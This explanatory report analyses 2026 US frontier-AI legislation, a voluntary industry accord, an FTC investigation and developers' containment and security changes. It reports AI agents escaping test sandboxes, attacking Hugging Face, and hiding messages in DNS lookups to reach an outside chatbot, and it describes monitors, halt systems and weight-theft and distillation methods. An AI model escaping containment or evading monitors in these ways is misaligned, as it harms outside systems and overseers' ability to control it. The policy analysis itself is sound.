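H.R. 9925 is much longer, and most of it concerns what companies must do before an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden used in 2023, and its requirements increase with a company's size.

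| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hire an outside auditor every year, and report regularly on risks from internal use of its models |
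| Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The licensed organisation would have to decide whether the plan itself was adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. The organisation would report at least every six months, and would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a catastrophe was imminent.

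The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone develop or release a cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An order could cover training and internal use as well as sales. It would normally extend to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so the developer could not get around it by distilling the model. The order would not bind an unrelated company that distilled the model on its own.

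The two bills give officials different emergency powers.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After an incident has occurred | When a catastrophe is imminent |
| How long it lasts | No limit in the text | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| First appeal | To the same Secretary, who has five days to decide | A hearing, decided within 30 days of the request |
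| Court review | Within 60 days of the order, in the D.C. Circuit | Only after the order becomes final, in the federal district court in Washington |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

On paper, the FRONTIER Act gives companies more protection, because the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that the evidence supported it. But this takes time. If Commerce served a provisional order on 1 March, the company would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and Commerce would have until 10 April to decide the case. The provisional order would last until 15 April at the latest, and a final order issued that day would run until 14 July. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse without making it final, the company would have lost 45 days and no court would have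 considered whether the order was justified, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. Commerce could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which limits the potential for abuse.

The bill would also override some state laws. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists recent statutes in California, New York and Illinois. States could no longer set their own rules on how frontier developers disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks, but could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said he preferred uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Companies would have one set of rules, but a state that wanted stricter reporting would have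 to persuade Congress.

### Would either bill have helped in the summer?

Lieu used the Commerce Department's June action against Anthropic to argue for his bill. He wrote that Washington had improvised with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown.

His description of the problem is fair, but his bill would not have solved it. Officials acted in June because they thought a jailbreak made a catastrophic cyberattack possible. Nobody had died, no model had resisted a shutdown, and no developer had lost control, so the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had no incident to base an order on. The bill also does not change export-control law, so Commerce could have sent the same letter.

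The FRONTIER Act fits the June case better, because it would let the Commerce Secretary act before any damage occurred. Officials could have restricted the model for certain users or until Anthropic improved a particular safeguard. Anthropic would have had a formal chance to answer, and might have repeated its argument that other public models could find the same flaws. The bill's text leaves that argument open to dispute. Its definition of catastrophic risk counts only help that "is not publicly available", but a separate exception for public information does not count what other AI models provide.

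The bill would also make these orders the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block a restriction imposed for that reason in any other way. But Commerce might say it was acting out of concern about foreign military access, which the bill doesn't cover, and the company would then have to prove the officials' real motive. The rule would be even less useful against informal requests. A court can declare a request unenforceable, but OpenAI had already agreed to limit GPT-5.6 without an enforceable order.

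The July break-ins expose a different weakness in the Kill Switch Act. Nearly all the known attacks began in tests of hacking ability, and the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the exclusion stopped applying to OpenAI's agents when they escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still trying to pass a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. The sponsors had good reason to protect deliberate tests of bad behaviour, since companies might otherwise avoid running them. The bill could keep that protection and still cover such attacks if it ended the exclusion when an agent reaches an outsider's system.

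The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a "loss of control" even if it happens in a test. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. The requirement would have changed little at OpenAI, which linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It might have made more difference at Anthropic, which found its fourth incident in August and disclosed it on 9 September.

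Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said on the day the bill was introduced that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, however, it could, because companies would report incidents to the Commerce Department confidentially. State attorneys general could ask for copies, but Congress would get only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. Confidentiality might encourage companies to report honestly, but an outside company would not learn from these reports that another developer's agents had been escaping for weeks unless officials chose to tell it.

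### One objection in the Senate

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, took a simpler approach with his AI Emergency Button Act. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. Kennedy worried that a model able to improve itself might escape human control.

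His bill would help a company that wants to stop a model and can't, but not one whose staff can stop it and see no need to. The latter happened at OpenAI in June, when the staff on call let a suspicious test continue.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI first. Kennedy refused, saying another study would cause more delay. The next day Paul told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, as Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported.

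Paul's worry about prescriptions depends on what counts as an advanced model. The House bills partly address it by setting thresholds for computing power and, in Lieu and Moran's bill, revenue. But the Kill Switch Act also covers large companies that run systems built on someone else's model, so it could apply to a big supplier of medical software. The bill directs officials to consider backup systems and the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when they write the rules. Paul's objection to the procedure is stronger, because unanimous consent would have let the Senate skip the committee work where members usually settle such details.

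Kennedy's bill can still go through a committee, but he told Fox News that he saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to do anything. Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley a safety bill, but senators expected neither these nor Kennedy's bill to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a more ambitious draft by Senate negotiators, which would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterms.

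LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act by 9 September other than its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. None of the three bills appears to have become law since then. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its last weeks, large developers would not have to publish their risk plans for another year.

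### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that several AI executives had signed a voluntary agreement after a meeting at the White House. Johnson called it "a statement of principles", with voluntary commitments and expectations for the industry (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the participating companies expected to review their internal controls, look for problems with the technology, carry out internal risk reviews and bring in outside auditors. He said there could be several layers of auditing. The White House had not released the full details that afternoon, so it was unclear exactly which activities the accord covered or how anyone would enforce it.

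Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The announcement included no penalty and named no agency to check compliance. Trump expected to choose an "AI czar" within three or four days, after consulting Johnson and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. By November the White House was promoting a new AI task force.

There is a reasonable case for signing an accord first and legislating later, because Congress had failed to agree on a bill and the companies could start an internal review the next morning. Outside auditors could be particularly useful because most of what the public knows about the summer's break-ins comes from the organisations responsible for them. Executives also have reason to prevent another break-in because, as Trump pointed out, their companies are at stake if something goes wrong.

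But a company can only police a rival's conduct if that conduct is visible to it. Outsiders traced OpenAI's agents across public websites, but no competitor could have found the incidents in Anthropic's old test records. An auditor could examine such records if the company allowed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, neither the auditor nor the developer could own a stake in the other, payment could not depend on the result, the auditor would see unredacted material, and the developer would have to publish the findings, with redactions, within 30 days. Without similar terms, a company could honour the accord by hiring a friendly auditor, limiting what it sees and keeping its report private.

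Companies could also leave the accord when it became expensive. A developer that delayed a model because of a bad audit would lose customers to one that had not signed or had ignored its auditor. A law would remove much of that advantage by imposing the same requirements on every developer it covered. Three weeks after the ceremony, OpenAI asked governments for binding security duties, which suggests that it did not consider voluntary promises enough.

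On the same day, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which is why CAISI's web page now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. A president can change the words that federal agencies use but not those in statutes, and both House bills take their definition of AI from a 2020 law that uses the old name. The change also makes the debate in Congress harder to follow, because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people at almost everything. Under the new terminology, a proposal like Sanders's to ban superintelligence could sound like a ban on ordinary chatbots.

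### The FTC investigation

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation had begun in the summer, before Trump and the executives announced the accord. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios.

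The FTC has no special authority over AI, but the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most kinds of business. Deception and unfairness have separate legal tests.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decisions. Suppose a developer tells customers that it deletes their conversations after 30 days, but its records show that it keeps them for a year. The FTC could show deception from the false promise alone, without proving that anyone had stolen the data. Documents about safeguards and privacy policies would let the agency compare what companies promised with what they did.

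A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The company need not have made a false promise. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use this rule against the hotel company Wyndham, whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal customers' card details. The FTC could try to apply the same rule to badly contained agents. Hugging Face's users could hardly have protected themselves against an OpenAI test they knew nothing about. But the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached only limited datasets and some credentials. OpenAI could also argue that testing models for hacking ability benefits the public, though it would have to explain why it needed to run the test with such weak containment.

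A company that receives an FTC subpoena can ask the agency to withdraw or narrow it. If the agency refuses and the company still doesn't comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and a company that defies the court risks being held in contempt. Executives who lie under oath can face criminal charges. The accord gives nobody comparable power, so an auditor who is denied access can only complain or resign.

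The FTC could therefore learn things the companies have not disclosed, such as who saw the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack and what they decided. It has less power to punish, because it usually can't impose a fine for a first violation of this kind. It tends to settle cases with an order that governs the company's conduct for years, and breaking that order can lead to large fines. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against a medical laboratory, LabMD, because it required reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing. An order that only required a developer to contain its agents properly could fail for the same reason.

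The FTC has not publicly accused either company of a specific violation, but Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant expense and change how it designs its models.

The FTC might also give the accord some legal force. If a company publicly promises an outside audit and never arranges one, the agency could argue that the company deceived its customers. But this argument only works for specific promises, because a company's claim that it takes safety seriously is hard to prove false. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to promise as little as possible.

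### Can "cybersecurity" replace the argument?

Two days after the accord, Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, welcomed Congress's interest in frontier models but warned that "cybersecurity" could become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. They pointed out that the three bills would give power to different institutions. Lieu and Moran's bill would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, Kennedy's to private companies, and Obernolte and Trahan's to the Commerce Department and independent auditors. The argument for the last arrangement is that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

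The warning applies to much of what officials did in 2026. Mythos gave them good evidence that models could find and exploit serious flaws. That evidence supports early testing, but it doesn't settle whether the NSA's director should have the final decision on which models are covered, whether outsiders may read an unclassified framework, or which companies get a new model first. Officials settled those questions mostly in private. In September they also asked developers to keep new models from British testers, citing the security of American systems but not publicly explaining the danger.

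The Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It would amend the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs CISA, which specializes in protecting computers and infrastructure. But the bill also covers models that hide their intentions or pursue goals nobody gave them, even if they hack nothing. CISA would need different expertise to judge those cases. Lawmakers may still prefer an agency that can respond to emergencies, but they should make that argument directly.

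What Fidler and Kristoffersen described can happen, but it did not happen every time. Officials and companies spent weeks arguing over whether the government should have a model for 90 days or 30, and both sides had to weigh security against delay. CISA's patching directive is another example, because it turns a general worry about hacking into four questions and a deadline. Cyber risk is also easier to test than many other fears about AI, because a tester can see whether a model completes a simulated attack.

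Obernolte and Trahan avoid the word by covering several kinds of catastrophe. They explicitly require a model's benefits to outweigh its risks, but they don't say how to compare the two. Experts have no widely accepted way to measure even offensive cyber ability, and a licensed verifier would also have to estimate the chance of a billion-dollar attack and weigh it against a model's benefits to medicine or business. Two careful verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for choosing and supervising verifiers, so much of the debate that Congress avoided would take place during that rulemaking.

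## How developers changed their own security and release practice: August to December 2026

OpenAI twice stopped frontier model training while Congress debated whether officials should be able to shut such models down. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. No US law required these steps, and most of what the public knows about them comes from the two companies.

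### OpenAI's two pauses

Developers train a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Agents learn much of their skill with tools in this later stage, so a model has to run code before its training is finished, often with many copies of the model running at once.

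Right after the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with a path to the internet, and checked each job before letting it restart. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

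The attack was one reason. Another was OpenAI's early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, had required safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company never meant to release it. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

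OpenAI's second pause followed another escape on 20 September, when an agent practising web search sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS service. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses. A computer cut off from the web can sometimes still look up names, and an agent can hide a message in the name it looks up. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI then stopped the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

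OpenAI's monitoring detected the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent ran for two and a half hours before staff stopped it. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff alerted to a likely breach of a critical boundary were expected to pause the run unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was in that category, staff should have paused the run in under an hour.

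### Training offline, and stopping within 35 seconds

OpenAI set out its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits the files and tools a model can access, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gave the fullest account of the document in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

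The company also built Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay arises because the computers running the model store a permission for a short time instead of checking for a new one at every step, so the model can continue until the stored copy expires. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. The halt works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research stop producing output, so a fault could interrupt a lot of harmless work.

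The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. In September, a faster switch would have helped little if staff spent most of the two and a half hours working out what was happening. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by automatically stopping a job when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This still depends on the monitors recognising the connection, which can be as unusual as the one in the DNS escape.

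OpenAI's monitors start with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. In August, OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company had not disclosed what share of its total computing power the monitoring covered. If it covered half, for example, monitoring would use about 10 percent of the total.

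### Reviews before a model leaves the laboratory

The November document divides a model's life into three stages, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, for ordinary work | Training to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
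| External release | Customers and the public | The same training and filters, plus investigation of misuse afterwards |

Moving a model to internal use carries the less familiar risk. A model that OpenAI has kept in isolation can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and the systems it uses to build and run its products. Before this move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. It also replays records of real programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI generally expects staff who use the model for coding to use an automatic reviewer that sends risky-looking actions back to them for a decision.

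This review covers models that only staff use, which the June order does not cover. But the reviewers are OpenAI's own people. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. Outside testers test the most capable models before their public release.

OpenAI also wants a written argument before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the term as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of a safety case must state a claim, give reasons and supply evidence that a critic can challenge.

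In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each generation of models brings new abilities. A safety case makes omissions in an argument easier for a reviewer to spot, provided the reviewer knows what to look for. For example, if OpenAI had argued in early September that an agent in training could not reach the internet, it could have listed its network blocks and the attacks that had failed to get through them, but the argument would have been wrong if nobody had thought to test DNS.

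### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the main purpose was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff moved from training and running models to safety and security projects. The models already on sale stayed available.

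Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* in December 2026 and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

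Amodei was describing how much a delay would hurt one company in a close race, while the forecasters estimated when dangerous abilities would arrive. The delay could plausibly have only a small effect on that date, because Anthropic's competitors have not promised to wait, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, so it can start the January run with better methods than it would have had in November. The delay can still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, since that benefit does not depend on slowing the whole field.

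Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Under the policy, it can still earn some money from a stronger model by offering it to vetted users through its restricted programmes. Amodei's announcement leaves Anthropic to judge when the filters are good enough.

As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes this as a waiting period before a model helps to improve its successors. The worry is that a model with hidden faults could pass them on, or speed up research so much that people can't check the results. Anthropic announced new Mythos models about every ten weeks between April and November. At that rate, a two-week wait would keep each model out of this research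 for about a fifth of its time as the newest model. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

Amodei wanted Congress to go further than his company had. He proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and rules to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press). He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, but the FRONTIER Act would take away much of that freedom.

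Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable pauses. All three have published safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features such policies share. A company with such a commitment decides for itself whether a model meets the conditions for halting.

### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, is the best-known yardstick for protecting weights. It described 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a supplier, and proposed five levels of security.

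| RAND's level | The attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers, in a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable states' hackers, in an operation they give top priority |

RAND's recommendations included keeping fewer copies of the model weights, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outsiders to attack the defences. In the same year, OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* described checking for unusual logins and limiting researchers' access to what their work required.

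Another method is to limit how fast data can leave a secure system, which slows theft because model files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy it over the network, and would have to avoid notice the whole time. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. They don't help against someone who walks out with a disk or gets enough control to turn them off.

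The companies have mostly made modest public claims about their security. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended level 2 on RAND's scale for models that greatly help hackers, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. In August 2025, xAI claimed its security could stop a motivated attacker who did not work for a state. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, so it had little reason to guard those. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the next generation of models needed better security than Anthropic "had at that time".

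### An intrusion and an arrest

In October, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

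Anthropic said the startup Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026). Each company had a commercial interest in its own account, because Cathedral sells security work and Anthropic had filed to go public that month.

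Even on Anthropic's account, the intrusion was a real failure. Salary records and private messages would help a foreign intelligence service choose an employee to bribe or write a convincing fake email. The intrusion did not show that an outsider could steal Claude, since a well-run company keeps its payroll and its weights on separate systems. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that it would work with Cathedral to test OpenAI's defences, using OpenAI's models. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised OpenAI in the announcement, but praise from a business partner is weak evidence that OpenAI is secure.

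In the other case, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty, and the accusation remains unproven.

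A hidden microphone could pick up a password, a release date or a discussion of an unpatched flaw, but it can't copy two terabytes of weights. OpenAI's statement about the weights relies on its own records, and a trial may establish who hid the device without testing whether those records are accurate.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Someone who can't steal a model's weights can still try to distil it by training another model on its answers, and collecting those answers costs little. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, which would cost $125,000 at the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April. If the questions were spread over 1,000 accounts, each account would send 1,000, which is hard to distinguish from a busy company's normal use.

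A developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as similar questions, shared payment details or activity that starts at the same moment. OpenAI uses agents and human reviewers to search for distillation afterwards, because they can combine evidence that a filter checking one request at a time would miss. Its *Security* page lists a 30 September announcement that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. Blocking suspicious accounts makes copying slower and more expensive, but it can't recover answers that the copier has already saved.

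### What made the companies change?

The companies had several motives at once, and outsiders can check some of the measures much more easily than others.

| Measure | Likeliest main cause | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses, offline training and halt system | Its own agents' escapes | Very little, unless OpenAI admits investigators |
| OpenAI's reviews and safety cases | The escapes, and its earlier safety policy | Only what the company publishes |
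| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Its leaders' worry about the speed of progress | Evaluators working inside the company could check |
| Anthropic's hold on general release | Fear of misuse | Anyone can see whether a model is on sale |
| Security of weights | The value of the weights, and fear of spies | Hired testers, and regulators with legal powers |
| Measures against distillation | Commercial interest | Almost nothing |

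The timing of OpenAI's changes suggests that they were mainly a response to incidents. The company suspended risky jobs immediately after the Hugging Face attack and stopped training again when another agent got online. Federal agencies published their voluntary guidance on containment in October, after OpenAI had made many of the changes. The company may also have wanted to show Congress that a law was unnecessary, since members of the House had introduced two shutdown bills in July. But OpenAI asked governments for binding security rules in October, so it was probably not trying only to avoid them. It has also promised to develop industry standards "with or without government support".

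The government more clearly influenced releases. After the GPT-5.6 request and the export letter to Anthropic, a developer with weak misuse filters had good reason to expect officials to step in. But there is no public evidence that officials asked for the hold on general release that Amodei announced in November.

The strongest legal pressure on developers to secure their model weights came from Europe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the equipment they run on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices for models covered by the act and distinguishes them from its own policy, which can go beyond what the law requires. In the US, Trump had told officials in June to work with industry on weight security, but he had not imposed a duty on developers. A company would want to protect its weights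 even without a legal duty, since they are worth far more to it than a fine.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused Anthropic's delay, but incidents may still have influenced his thinking. In a September essay, he gave two reasons for the industry to slow down, and one was the Hugging Face attack, according to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, including at Anthropic.

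Commercial interest is harder to rule out. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only 11 days when Amodei announced the delay, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that they rose on the news. One day's movement is weak evidence of what investors thought, but it shows that a delay need not lower a company's share price. Nolan also described growing criticism of Anthropic from people who work on AI safety, whom the company had once counted as allies. Anthropic recruits from that community, and Amodei wrote that many people had joined because of the company's responsible practices.

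The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's account of its own record. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, but said that sometimes it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that aren't obvious. His caution is reasonable for the November delay, because an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start pretraining on time.

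Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, as Amodei promised in September. He conceded then that in the company's published reports on its models "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The evaluators could check whether the January run starts only after security has improved, and whether researchers wait 14 days. The public would benefit only if the evaluators could report a broken promise without Anthropic's permission.
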